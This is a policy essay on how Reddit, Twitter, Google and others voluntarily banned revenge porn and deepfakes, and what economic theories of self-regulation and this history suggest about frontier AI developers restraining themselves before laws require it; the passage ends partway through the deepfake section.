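# What fast voluntary platform takedowns reveal about self-regulation by frontier AI developers

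## What counts as a voluntary takedown, and the law that left room for it

Between 2015 and 2020, large online platforms such as Reddit, Twitter and Facebook banned several kinds of content that no US law required them to remove. The main ones were revenge porn (sexual images of a person posted without their consent), pornographic deepfakes (images or videos made or altered with AI to show a real person) and terrorist propaganda. Some of the bans came within days of the first press reports. Researchers now often group revenge porn and pornographic deepfakes together as non-consensual intimate images, a term that covers both real and synthetic pictures.

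A takedown rule is voluntary if a platform bans a kind of content and enforces the ban without a law requiring it to. The platform's motive does not matter, so a ban adopted for fear of losing advertisers still counts as voluntary. The history of these bans bears on whether the companies that build the most capable AI models will restrain themselves before a law requires them to.

### How a platform removes content

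*Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), a report by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, describes the usual sequence of moderation. It draws partly on two years of discussions with six services, including Facebook, YouTube and Reddit. The platform first writes a rule. When a user uploads something, software compares the file with a database of known banned material and blocks any match. Everything else goes live, typically within seconds. A classifier (software trained to spot likely violations) may then flag a post, or a user or outside organisation may report it. A human moderator usually decides whether the post breaks the rule, although some services let software remove posts by itself, most often spam. If the post breaks the rule, the platform takes it down and may also penalise the person who posted it, for example with a temporary ban on posting. The person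 can usually appeal.

Very few services check everything before publication, so a banned post stays up until somebody notices it and a moderator reaches it in the queue. Ofcom concludes that this process limits how many people see banned material but cannot guarantee that nobody will. A company can therefore announce a strict rule and spend very little on the moderators needed to enforce it.

Reddit's 2015 ban on revenge porn depended almost entirely on people reporting images. CNNMoney reported at the time that a woman who found a nude image of herself had to email Reddit to ask for its removal, and that the same image could still turn up elsewhere on the site.

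Hashes, which are short digital fingerprints that software computes from files, deal with part of that problem. Services can share hashes without sharing the pictures, and each can block a known picture at upload. For photographs they mostly use perceptual hashes, which are meant to stay nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses the image. Platforms have long used a system of this kind, PhotoDNA, against child sexual abuse material, and several have since joined StopNCII, which does the same for intimate images of adults. Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, call hashing only a partial solution, because a person who edits the picture can often get it past the filter. Hashing also can't block a picture that nobody has reported yet, which includes every new deepfake.

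### Section 230

US platforms were free to write such rules, or to write none, largely because of Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996. The section, titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* in the U.S. Code, bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. It also protects a service that removes material in good faith because it considers the material obscene, excessively violent, harassing "or otherwise objectionable", even where the Constitution protects the speech. Someone defamed in a Facebook comment can sue the commenter but generally not Facebook. A user who sues Facebook for deleting a post will usually lose.

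Courts read the first part broadly. The Congressional Research Service's briefing *Section 230* (2024) traces this reading to a 1997 appeals court decision, which held that the shield covers a publisher's ordinary choices, such as whether to publish, withdraw, postpone or alter content. Judges have since dismissed claims for defamation, negligence, housing discrimination and cyberstalking on that basis. Platforms could therefore lawfully leave a post up or take it down as a business decision.

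Two of the statute's five exceptions matter most here. Section 230 doesn't stop federal prosecutors from charging a platform with a federal crime, although most courts still apply its immunity when a private person sues over a violation of criminal law. It also doesn't protect platforms from claims under intellectual property law, including copyright. The remaining exceptions cover state laws consistent with the section, communications privacy law and, since 2018, certain sex trafficking claims.

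These exceptions did not cover intimate images of adults. When Reddit changed its policy in 2015, only a few states had laws against revenge porn, and CNNMoney judged them largely ineffective against a site that Section 230 protected. By 2024, 48 states and Washington, D.C., had such laws, according to Qiwei and colleagues. Most punish the person who shared the image but do little to help the victim get it removed. Until Congress passed the Take It Down Act in 2025, a platform could ignore a victim's removal request without breaking federal law.

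Section 230 does not protect a service for content it developed itself, and many courts ask whether the service "materially contributed" to whatever made the content illegal. Under that test, a company whose model generates a picture on request is in a weaker position than a company that stores a picture someone else made. Even without that protection, the Congressional Research Service points out, a plaintiff must still show that the company broke some other law.

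The shield has also become less useful to platforms since they adopted the bans. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled in *California v. Meta* that a company cannot immediately appeal a trial judge's denial of Section 230 protection. In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that opposes the ruling, Cope (2026) expects services to remove more speech to avoid the cost of long lawsuits. If she is right, legal expense will motivate some future takedowns more than it did the earlier ones.

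### Notice and takedown

Because Section 230 leaves copyright out, Congress made a separate bargain for it in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. A service that removes infringing material when the owner complains gets a "safe harbor", meaning that it owes no damages for what its users uploaded. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* explains the procedure, which lawyers call notice and takedown:

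1. The copyright owner sends the service a signed notice that identifies the work and the infringing copy. The sender declares under penalty of perjury that he or she is the owner or acts for the owner.
2. The service promptly removes the copy or blocks access to it.
3. The service tells the user who uploaded it.
4. The user may send back a counter-notice, also under penalty of perjury, stating that the removal was a mistake.
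5. The service restores the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the owner has meanwhile gone to court.

A service must also close the accounts of repeat infringers. It generally does not have to search for infringing files on its own, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) Safe Harbor Provisions for Online Service Providers* (2020).

Only the copyright owner or the owner's agent can send a notice. The owner of a photograph's copyright is normally whoever took it, so a woman can use the procedure against a stolen selfie but usually not against a picture that a former partner took of her. She generally can't use it against a deepfake made by a stranger either.

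The Copyright Office describes responding to notices as "always voluntary", which is accurate in a narrow sense. A service may ignore every notice, but it then loses the safe harbor and risks a lawsuit in which a court can award up to $30,000 per work, or $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For most of the law's history, that risk was enough to make large services comply.

The risk shrank in March 2026, when the Supreme Court threw out a $1 billion verdict against an internet provider that had kept serving customers after repeated reports of illegal downloading. In *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, the Court held that a provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it intended that infringement; knowing about it is not enough. The Congressional Research Service, in *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), expects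 the ruling to make suits against online platforms and AI companies harder too. Justice Sotomayor, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, warned that internet providers now have little reason to follow the procedure. The law firm Perkins Coie, in *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers*, thinks most services will follow it anyway for the extra protection. The next few years should show how much of this removal work continues now that the legal threat is weaker.

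### How a card payment reaches a website

A website that charges its users also depends on payment companies, which have nothing to do with its content. When a customer pays by card, the site passes the card details to a payment processor, a firm that handles payments for merchants. The processor, working with the merchant's bank, sends a request to approve the payment to a card network, usually Visa or Mastercard. The network forwards the request to the bank that issued the card, which approves or refuses it. If the bank approves, the money moves from the customer's bank to the merchant's bank, less fees.

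The networks write the rules for everyone in this chain. They deal mostly with banks, not individual websites, but a bank that breaks the rules can face fines, so banks include those rules in their contracts with merchants. A network, bank or processor can therefore end a site's card income without a court order. Section 230 doesn't help the site, because it limits liability for content and doesn't create a right to payment services.

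### Frontier developers and their promises

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), California's SB 53 applies to companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

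These companies make two kinds of promise. A voluntary commitment is a public promise, often made to a government, that carries no specific legal penalty if the company breaks it. Seven AI companies made such commitments to the White House in July 2023. At the time, Ee and O'Brien questioned in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* how much force they would have without legislation behind them. A safety framework is a more detailed, published policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for, such as help with biological weapons, and what it will do if it finds them.

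Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents and are now only partly so. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk*, 2025). Large frontier developers must now publish a framework and comply with it, but what they promise in it is still mostly up to them. The bill sets no standards for these disclosures, according to an analysis prepared for the California Assembly. Developers must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. New York and Illinois have since passed laws on frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, finds that California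 still has no substantive safety standard that a model must meet before release.

Restricting a model differs from deleting a post. A post is a single item made by someone else. A platform can locate it, review it, and use hash matching to block copies. A model produces new output for each request, so its developer has no finished item to delete. The developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, switch off a feature, limit who gets access, or withhold the model. Most of these measures also block some harmless uses, and all of them restrict a product that the company built and sells.

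The harm can also be harder to see. A journalist can find revenge porn on a website in an afternoon, whereas a dangerous capability may appear only in specialised tests, many of which the developer runs itself. Some restrictions also come too late once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because anyone can keep a copy and run it, and the developer cannot recall it. Ee and O'Brien observed in 2023 that Meta had released some of its most advanced models this way, while most of its rivals were more reluctant to do so.

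### Degrees of "voluntary"

Few companies adopt a ban when no law is in prospect. When Reddit adopted its ban in 2015, Representative Jackie Speier of California was already leading an effort to draft a federal law against revenge porn, and CNNMoney suggested that the threat alone could push more sites to act. It said Reddit might have acted because its culture had really changed, because it feared future criminal liability, or because it wanted to grow the business. An outsider looking at a single case has no good way to tell which of these explanations apply.

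Frontier developers are now in a similar position. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws. A developer that tightens its own rules while such a bill is being negotiated may be trying to prevent the law, shape it, or get used to it early.

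It is most useful to call a ban voluntary if no law required it on the day the company announced it, and to count any threatened law among the pressures behind it. Under this definition, a ban that follows a minister's ultimatum is still voluntary, but it is weak evidence that companies will act without government pressure.

### Three questions for every case

The number of days between public exposure of a harm and a platform's new rule depends on where the count begins. Stolen photographs of celebrities spread across Reddit in 2014, and critics faulted the company for removing them slowly, but it did not adopt its new rule until the following year. Counting from a later news story would make Reddit look much faster. The fairest starting point is usually the first prominent report that named the platform, with a note of how long the material had already been there.

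Platforms often publish the number of items they removed, but that figure is little evidence that they enforced a rule unless we also know how many items they missed. Some services now estimate what share of all views went to banned material, which Ofcom regards as a valuable addition. Outsiders can also test enforcement by reporting banned material and timing the response.

Did the company keep the rule once it became hard to keep? Many bans are easy to keep at first, because the material brings in little money and embarrasses the company. That may change later, when a new owner wants looser rules, a competitor permits what the company forbids, or customers will pay for what was banned.

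## Theories of when companies restrain themselves before the law does

Most theories of self-regulation start from what a company expects to lose if it does nothing. A voluntary ban costs the company money in lost business and moderators' wages, and the company will accept that cost if it expects a new law, a scandal or the loss of a supplier to cost more. Scholars disagree about how far this reasoning holds when competitors are free to ignore the ban.

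### Restraint as a way to head off a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, explain voluntary restraint as a way to prevent a political campaign for regulation. Consumers may want a law against pollution, but to get one they have to organise supporters, pay for lobbying and follow the bill to the end. They will do this only if the law would give them much more than they already have. Firms can therefore prevent the campaign by voluntarily cutting pollution enough that the further cuts a law would bring no longer justify the money and effort.

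A simplified version fits in one line. Let B(law) be the benefit consumers expect from a law, B(voluntary) the benefit they already get from the firms' own restraint, and F the cost of a campaign. Consumers campaign only if

B(law) − B(voluntary) > F

Firms that want to prevent the campaign choose the least restraint that makes this inequality false. If F is very high, nobody will campaign even if the firms do nothing, so they do nothing. If F is close to zero, preventing the campaign requires nearly as much restraint as the law would, and firms may prefer to risk legislation. Voluntary restraint benefits firms most between these extremes, and it is normally weaker than what a law would have required.

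Maxwell and his co-authors tested the idea on releases of toxic chemicals in the United States, using membership of conservation groups as an indirect measure of how likely regulation was. Firms cut their releases more when membership rose. But people who join conservation groups also buy products and take jobs, so firms may have been responding partly to customers and staff.

Experiments have since tested the other half of the argument, that voluntary action reduces demand for a law. Political Science Now's *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* summarises a study in which researchers told voters, activists and government officials about voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

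Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* describes a "preemption problem," in which a voluntary scheme can weaken political support for binding rules. Critics of AI self-regulation consider this a serious drawback. A platform's quick ban may help victims and also be one reason a stronger law never passes. If the threat of a law produced the bans, lawmakers who take them as proof that no law is needed and drop the threat also remove the platforms' reason to keep the bans.

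### The free-rider problem

Each firm in an industry decides separately whether to restrain itself, and each would like the others to pay. If one chemical company spends heavily on safety, the whole industry's reputation improves a little, and competitors benefit without spending anything. Economists call this free riding. Ian Maitland argued in 1985 that it holds back even well-meaning managers, because no firm can be sure that its rivals will interpret their obligations as strictly as it does.

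The US chemical industry is an unusually well-measured test case. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every chemical company. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish between companies. In October 1989 the main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded with Responsible Care, a code of conduct that all its members had to adopt.

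The chemical industry's Responsible Care code contained more than 100 management practices but left each company to set its own pollution targets. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that a firm could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by redesigning its production or by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress every year, and no outsider had to check. A board member of the industry association described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

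King and Lenox examined whether such a programme could change behaviour without penalties. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database of emissions that factories must report, to follow 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. For each branch of the industry and each year, they estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit, and scored every plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate. They combined the scores of each company's plants to see whether the company was becoming cleaner or dirtier relative to its peers.

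The companies that joined the programme tended to be larger and better known than the rest, and to pollute more for their size and sector. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, but only non-members began to improve faster after 1990.

The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant, largely because few firms joined or left in those years, which left little change to measure. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. But membership did not speed up improvement in any version of the analysis.

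Two kinds of opportunism could produce this result. Poor performers could join to hide among better ones (adverse selection), and any member could adopt the code on paper but skip the expensive work (moral hazard). King and Lenox add that the companies had set out to protect their reputation, which a trade association can improve by influencing public opinion without reducing pollution. A platform that bans something after a bad news story can likewise choose between reducing the harm and only improving its reputation.

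The nuclear power industry did better, according to research by Joseph Rees that King and Lenox use for comparison. US operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. It had far fewer members than the chemical association, and regulation limited the competition among them. It could also turn to the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had the power to close plants. The institute twice gave the Commission its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the Commission ordered a shutdown. King later argued more generally, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that programmes that work draw on the coercive power of campaign groups or governments, and often have third parties check compliance.

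### Conditions that favour restraint

Large digital platforms are few, like companies in the nuclear industry, and have had no regulator of their own, like those in the chemical industry. In *Can Self-Regulation Save Digital Platforms?*, Cusumano, Gawer and Yoffie (2021) compared several platforms with older industries, including film, broadcasting and airline reservations. They conclude that companies take self-regulation seriously when they can afford it and believe that a government will otherwise step in. Most do little without such a threat, and when the threat is real but compliance would be very expensive, they prefer to lobby and litigate.

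In their history of Hollywood, the prospect of legislation helped bring about a rule, but it took a threat to ticket sales to get it enforced. American film studios formed a trade association in 1922, largely to prevent censorship, and it issued a list of things to avoid. Producers mostly dismissed its guidelines as bad for business. Legislators in 44 states then introduced more than a hundred bills for stricter regulation, and in 1930 the association adopted a tougher code. Enforcement remained loose until a Catholic organisation, the Legion of Decency, threatened to call for boycotts.

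Cusumano and his colleagues also found that restraint was often more successful when competitors acted together, since no firm then took on a burden that its rivals avoided. Agreement on what to ban helped too. Almost everyone accepted that platforms should remove terrorist propaganda and images of child abuse, but hate speech had no settled definition.

They describe their sample as small and exploratory. Governments were also threatening to intervene in all the older industries they chose, so these cases offer little evidence about what companies do when no law is in prospect. The scheme also does not treat suppliers separately, even though one of the platforms in the study, Pornhub, deleted most of its videos in the same two weeks that card companies stopped serving it.

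In *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, Loke (2021) looked for precedents closer to AI. He collected 20 leads and spent an hour or two scoring each on whether private actors led the effort, whether the risk fell on third parties and whether it concerned a technology. Six cases scored well and had enough documentation to study. The two most successful were the campaign by Leo Szilard and other physicists in 1939 and 1940 to keep nuclear research from reaching Germany, and the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on precautions for recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different sources). The others came from nanotechnology and later biology.

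Loke found five conditions that seemed to make such efforts more likely:

- **A visible risk.** The physicists acted as war approached, and Asilomar followed experiments with potentially dangerous results. In nanotechnology, where the danger stayed abstract, self-governance failed.
- **A government that might step in.** The scientists at Asilomar wanted to avoid regulation by outsiders. Szilard's campaign is the exception, since no such threat seems to have driven it.
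- **A small field.** Szilard could contact many of the leading physicists himself.
- **Support from gatekeepers.** Scientific journals could refuse to publish a dangerous paper, and large customers could insist on safety checks.
- **Support from respected scientists.** Enrico Fermi's reluctant decision to withhold a result was a turning point in Szilard's campaign. Unanimity was unnecessary: James Watson, among others, voted against the Asilomar recommendations.

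Loke calls his ratings highly subjective and is wary of inferring causes from six cases, many of them from biotechnology. Because he studied cases in which people tried to govern themselves, he can say more about why some attempts succeeded than about how often an industry makes no attempt.

Of the six cases, the commercial one is closest to the platforms' position. Companies that make DNA to order began to screen their customers and orders in case somebody tried to assemble a dangerous pathogen. Four firms controlled 80% of the market, and large pharmaceutical companies pressed them to screen. Kuiken (2018) adds that screening cost little and that the firms feared liability if they ignored federal guidance. He also lists what could undo the arrangement, including new suppliers in China and India and small machines that let users make DNA themselves. Loke notes that the government guidance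 was weaker than either of the two standards the companies had already written, which gives little reason to expect officials to tighten what industry begins.

### A worked example

The pressures in these studies fit into a single comparison. A company that cares only about money adopts a rule if

C < L + R + (s × D)

Here C is the cost of the rule to the company, including lost sales. L is the expected legal loss the rule avoids, which is the reduction in the chance of a penalty multiplied by the penalty's size. R is the reputational loss avoided, such as revenue from advertisers who would have left. In the last term, s is the chance that an essential supplier, such as a card network or cloud provider, withdraws unless the company acts, and D is the revenue that depends on that supplier.

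The table applies the comparison to three imaginary decisions. **All the numbers are invented.** Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| | Closing a small forum on a large site | Removing unverified videos from a card-dependent site | Delaying a leading AI model by three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the rule (C) | 0.2 | 30 | 600 |
| Legal loss avoided (L) | 0.1 | 5 | 250 |
| Reputational loss avoided (R) | 3 | 2 | 300 |
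| Supplier term (s × D) | 0.1% × 500 = 0.5 | 40% × 150 = 60 | 1% × 15,000 = 150 |
| Total loss avoided | 3.6 | 67 | 700 |
| Decision | Adopt | Adopt | Adopt |

All three companies adopt the rule, but they differ in how committed they are to it, which their announcements alone may not show. The differences become visible when one pressure disappears, or when a competitor that hasn't changed its practices takes some of a company's customers.

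| What changes | Small forum | Card-dependent site | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The legal threat lapses | 3.5 against 0.2: keep | 62 against 30: keep | 450 against 600: drop |
| Public attention fades | 0.6 against 0.2: keep | 65 against 30: keep | 400 against 600: drop |
| The supplier loses interest | 3.1 against 0.2: keep | 7 against 30: drop | 550 against 600: drop |
| A rival does not follow | 3.6 against 0.3: keep | 67 against 50: keep | 700 against 2,000: drop |

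The large site keeps its ban in every row because the forum is worth little to it. The ban's benefit would fall below its cost only if public attention and the supplier's concern both vanished, leaving a benefit of 0.1. Reddit's 2018 ban on pornographic deepfakes may have been a decision of this kind.

The card-dependent site depends almost entirely on one supplier, but this dependence also gives it some protection against rivals. If Visa and Mastercard apply their rules to every site in the business, a competitor cannot easily take the site's customers by keeping the banned videos, and the cost may never rise to 50.

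The AI developer's reasons to delay its model only narrowly outweigh the cost, so losing any one pressure reverses the decision. A rival's release weakens the case for delay the most because it raises the cost of waiting. Most customers wait while every developer is holding back, but once a competitor offers a similar model, a three-month delay can permanently lose the developer contracts. The developer would still delay if, for instance, a serious accident had raised the legal and reputational costs of release into the billions.

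The comparison leaves out that managers sometimes act on principle and that the pressures are rarely independent. One newspaper investigation can alarm advertisers, legislators and card companies in the same week. The comparison also treats announcing a rule and enforcing it as a single decision, and it includes harm to other people only if a court, a customer or a supplier makes the company pay for it. A three-month delay that prevented a disaster might therefore be well worth it to society and still look like a mistake to the developer.

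### The dispute over what the platforms' record shows

Writers who draw lessons for AI from social media disagree about how much public pressure achieved. In *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media’s Tribulations*, Carozza and Nossel (2025) argue that scandals over election interference, mental health and genocide made the platforms take safety more seriously. They point out that X still removes child exploitation and harassment under Elon Musk, and that Meta still has roughly 80 pages of content rules after loosening some of them. Both belong to the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation, so they have some stake in the answer. They also credit European regulation with part of the progress, which makes it hard to tell how much public pressure achieved on its own.

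Paul Barrett of New York University drew on the same history to argue for earlier regulation. He was lead author of *Safeguarding AI* (2023), a report from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights that urged governments to begin regulating the existing harms of AI. AIwire (2023) quoted him warning against repeating "the mistake made with social media companies", which became pervasive before anyone dealt firmly with their dangers. Public pressure may have improved the platforms eventually, but on this view it came too late to be a model for AI.

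Some defenders of voluntary rules make a more modest case. Mueller (2026) calls private standards a "second-best" approach for a world where ideal regulation is out of reach. A witness before Canada's parliament called self-regulation a good intermediate step because companies can start quickly, but warned that they will have an incentive to cut corners until the same mandatory rules apply to everyone (openparliament.ca).

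Linda Griffin, a vice president at Mozilla, doubts that companies keep such promises even for that long. In *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI*, Griffin (2023) describes voluntary AI commitments without penalties or a watchdog as a handshake agreement that companies will probably break. She cites decades of private companies ignoring rules they wrote themselves. She is essentially describing the same moral hazard as King and Lenox, and it would apply even to a company with no competitors.

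David Evan Harris, who worked on civic integrity and responsible AI at Facebook and Meta from 2018 to 2023, argues that competition undermines companies' self-restraint. He told a US Senate subcommittee that when one technology company tries to be responsible, a less responsible one "steps in to fill the void" (Harris, 2024, *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris*). In 2018 Facebook began to show fewer viral videos and more posts from friends and family, under the slogan "time well spent". TikTok supplied the videos instead, and Facebook and Instagram later promoted their own short videos, called Reels, to win users back.

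The example is suggestive but does not settle much about takedowns. Facebook had reduced something its users enjoyed, which is a bigger sacrifice than banning revenge porn, and TikTok might well have grown anyway. An article from *The New York Times* that Harris attached to his testimony fits his argument better. Google had chatbot technology similar to OpenAI's but held back for as long as its competitors did, partly from fear of what a chatbot might say. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within nine days Google's chief executive had decided to prepare a set of AI products immediately. Google's lawyers drew up a "green lane" for faster safety approvals.

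If Carozza and Nossel are right, platforms should have kept enforcing the bans after the press lost interest. Griffin's reasoning suggests that the rules stayed in place while enforcement weakened. If Harris is right, companies will have retreated openly, mainly where restraint lost them customers. A ban on revenge porn should then last, because few people leave a large site over such a ban, but a promise to pause AI development, like the one Anthropic withdrew in February 2026, should be much harder to keep.

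## Revenge porn in 2015 and deepfakes in 2018: bans under press scrutiny

Reddit, Twitter, Facebook, Google and Microsoft all announced rules against revenge porn between February and July 2015. Three years later, several platforms applied similar rules to pornographic deepfakes, in some cases within hours of a reporter's question. Neither set of bans cost the companies much. Even so, after a scandal in which its own forums played a large part, Reddit took almost six months to write the first of these rules.

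### The photographs stolen in 2014

In late August 2014, dozens of nude photographs, mostly of female celebrities, appeared on the message board 4chan and soon spread through Reddit and Twitter. Hackers had stolen the pictures from phones and online accounts. Jennifer Lawrence, Kate Upton and Kaley Cuoco were among the victims, according to TheWrap's *Reddit Bans ‘Involuntary Pornography’ on Heels of Google’s Blogger Crackdown*.

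Reddit consists of thousands of forums, called subreddits, which users set up and run. One of them, r/thefappening, existed to collect the stolen pictures. Reddit closed it in September, but its chief executive, Yishan Wong, wrote that the company had no plan to change its policy (CNNMoney). The company explained that people should choose to do what is right, but "as much as possible, we will not force you to do it" (International Business Times, *Reddit Fappening Ban Triggers Outraged Response From Nude Photo Distributor*).

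Reddit had only five firm rules at the time, which the Daily Herald listed. They prohibited spam, vote manipulation, posting personal information, breaking the site and sexual images of minors. None mentioned nude photographs of adults. Reddit finally removed the celebrities' pictures on grounds of copyright, not privacy.

Reddit had previously waited for press criticism before banning a forum. *Reddit and the Fourth Estate* (Habib and Nithyanand, 2021) recounts the case of r/jailbait, a forum for provocative pictures of minors that users had voted the best subreddit of 2008. Anderson Cooper criticised it on CNN in September 2011, and Reddit banned it the following month. Similar forums that he had not mentioned, such as r/asianjailbait, stayed open.

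In 2014, however, heavy press coverage led Reddit to close a forum but not to change the site's rules. Wong then resigned abruptly, and Reddit adopted the new rule under Ellen Pao, the interim chief executive.

### From Reddit to Microsoft in five months

On 24 February 2015 Reddit announced that it would ban posting or linking to nude or sexual images of people without their permission. The rule took effect on 10 March because Reddit gives users two weeks' notice of changes to its privacy policy, according to The Daily Dot's *Reddit bans non consensual nudes* (2015). The company admitted that it had "missed a chance to be a leader in social media" the year before. Co-founder Alexis Ohanian told *The New York Times* that he wanted Reddit to set a standard for respecting users' privacy.

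Jessica Moreno, Reddit's head of community, reported in an essay for CNN Money that victims had sent 15 requests between the announcement and 30 March, and two more in April by the time of writing. The drop may mean that the rule discouraged people from posting such pictures, which was one of its aims. It may also mean that few victims knew they could email Reddit, or that they never found the pictures. Either way, handling 17 requests in about two months was very little work for a large company.

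On 11 March, 15 days after Reddit's announcement, Twitter added a line to its rules banning intimate pictures taken or distributed without the subject's consent. In a memo leaked the month before, its chief executive, Dick Costolo, had said "we suck at dealing with abuse and trolls" (Rayman, 2015, *Twitter bans ‘revenge porn’*). Twitter promised to suspend an offending account until its owner proved that the person pictured had agreed to the picture being both taken and published, according to Without My Consent's *Official Statement* (2015). The group, which campaigns for victims of online harassment, welcomed the change.

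Motherboard, the technology site of Vice, was more sceptical and called rewriting the rules "by far the easiest" part. A victim still had to find the picture, report it and prove that she was the person in it. Even a successful complaint to Reddit or Twitter often removed only a link, because the file was on another site such as Imgur. Motherboard conceded that removing pictures case by case might be the best anyone could do without banning all adult content. Researchers later tested enforcement on X, as Twitter is now called.

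Facebook and its subsidiary Instagram had already banned all nudity, so their announcements that spring probably changed less, but they gave victims a specific rule to cite. C.A. Goldberg, a law firm for victims, considered this valuable in April 2015 because a victim no longer had to send a technical copyright notice or show who had taken the picture.

Google joined on 19 June. In *"Revenge porn" and Search*, Singhal (2015) wrote that the company had always wanted its search results to reflect the whole web, but would now remove nude or sexually explicit images shared without consent from those results if the person shown asked. He called the policy "narrow and limited" and compared it to Google's existing practice of removing bank account numbers and signatures. The images would stay on the websites that hosted them.

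Microsoft announced its version on 22 July. Beauchere, the company's chief online safety officer, promised in *‘Revenge porn’* to remove links to the pictures from the Bing search engine worldwide, and to block access to the pictures on the storage service OneDrive and the games network Xbox Live. People could already report such pictures, but Microsoft now gave them a dedicated web page. Between July and December 2015 Microsoft received 537 requests and acted on 338, or 63%. When it did not act, it was usually because it needed more information, or because the picture contained no nudity or did not identify the victim.

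### The law and the campaigners

No US law required these rules, but the law was changing quickly. In 2005, only New Jersey prohibited disclosing nude images without consent. By 2015, 25 states had made it a crime (Citron, 2015, *Online Engagement on Equal Terms*), more than CNNMoney's phrase "only a few states" had suggested in February. Section 230 still protected the platforms, however.

The federal bill that Representative Jackie Speier was preparing might have removed some of that protection. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor in Miami, was helping to draft it, and Techdirt's *Federal Revenge Porn Bill Will Look To Criminalize Websites* attacked it as an attempt to make sites liable for what their users posted. Rugg (2015), in *Google Joins Twitter and Facebook in Banning Revenge Porn*, thought technology companies were trying "to get out ahead of federal regulations". If so, they acted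 a year before the 2016 bill that grew out of Franks's model statute, and ten years before Congress enacted a removal requirement in 2025.

Prosecutors and regulators were already acting against websites devoted to revenge porn. In January 2015 the Federal Trade Commission announced a settlement that banned one operator from the business. California prosecuted Kevin Bollaert, who published people's intimate photographs with their personal details and charged victims for removal. He received eight years in prison. Reddit and Twitter did not operate this way, so the cases posed little direct legal risk to them, but the cases made it harder to dismiss revenge porn as an unavoidable part of life online.

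Kamala Harris, then California's attorney general, also dealt directly with the large companies. In February 2015 she brought together technology companies, victims' advocates, legislators and police, according to the California Attorney General's *Cyber exploitation fact sheet*. The resulting task force catalogued industry practices, which the California Attorney General's *Cyber exploitation best practices* offered as examples for companies to adapt. Harris also had political reasons for the initiative. She was running for the US Senate when she presented its results in October, as the Los Angeles Times noted in *California gives victims of revenge porn a new way to strike back* (2015).

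Several of the people pressing the companies had been victims themselves. Holly Jacobs was studying for a doctorate when she found nude photographs of herself, which she had shared only with a boyfriend, on more than 300 websites. She sent copyright notices, but most of the sites ignored them, according to *Addressing Cyber Harassment* (Citron, 2015). Jacobs later founded the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which lobbied both legislators and technology companies. Franks, who led its work on legislation, wanted Google to change its algorithm so that revenge porn would be hard to find, The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Why an algorithm may be the answer to fight 'revenge porn'*. Google chose instead to remove individual results on request, so victims still had to find them.

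Danielle Citron, a law professor at the University of Maryland, began advising Harris in the autumn of 2014 and also advised Facebook, Twitter and Reddit on their policies about nude images, according to Stanford CIS's *Social media sites may be better than the law at blocking revenge*.

In 2015, Citron wrote that the platforms had banned revenge porn "one by one" that year. She attributed the change to a new understanding of free expression. Earlier commentators had worried about silencing harassers, but companies now recognised that harassment silences its victims, who close their accounts and withdraw from debate. Twitter's general counsel gave much the same reason for its new policies. Citron thought much remained to be done but concluded, "let's take our wins where we can." She knew the companies' thinking unusually well, but she had also helped to shape the policies she was judging.

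### Deepfakes

In December 2017 Motherboard found a Reddit user called "deepfakes" who was using machine learning to put celebrities' faces into pornographic videos. He posted them on r/CelebFakes, where people had for years shared similar photographs edited by hand. His admirers soon set up r/deepfakes. In early January another user released FakeApp, a program that made the technique much easier, and r/deepfakes grew to about 90,000 subscribers.

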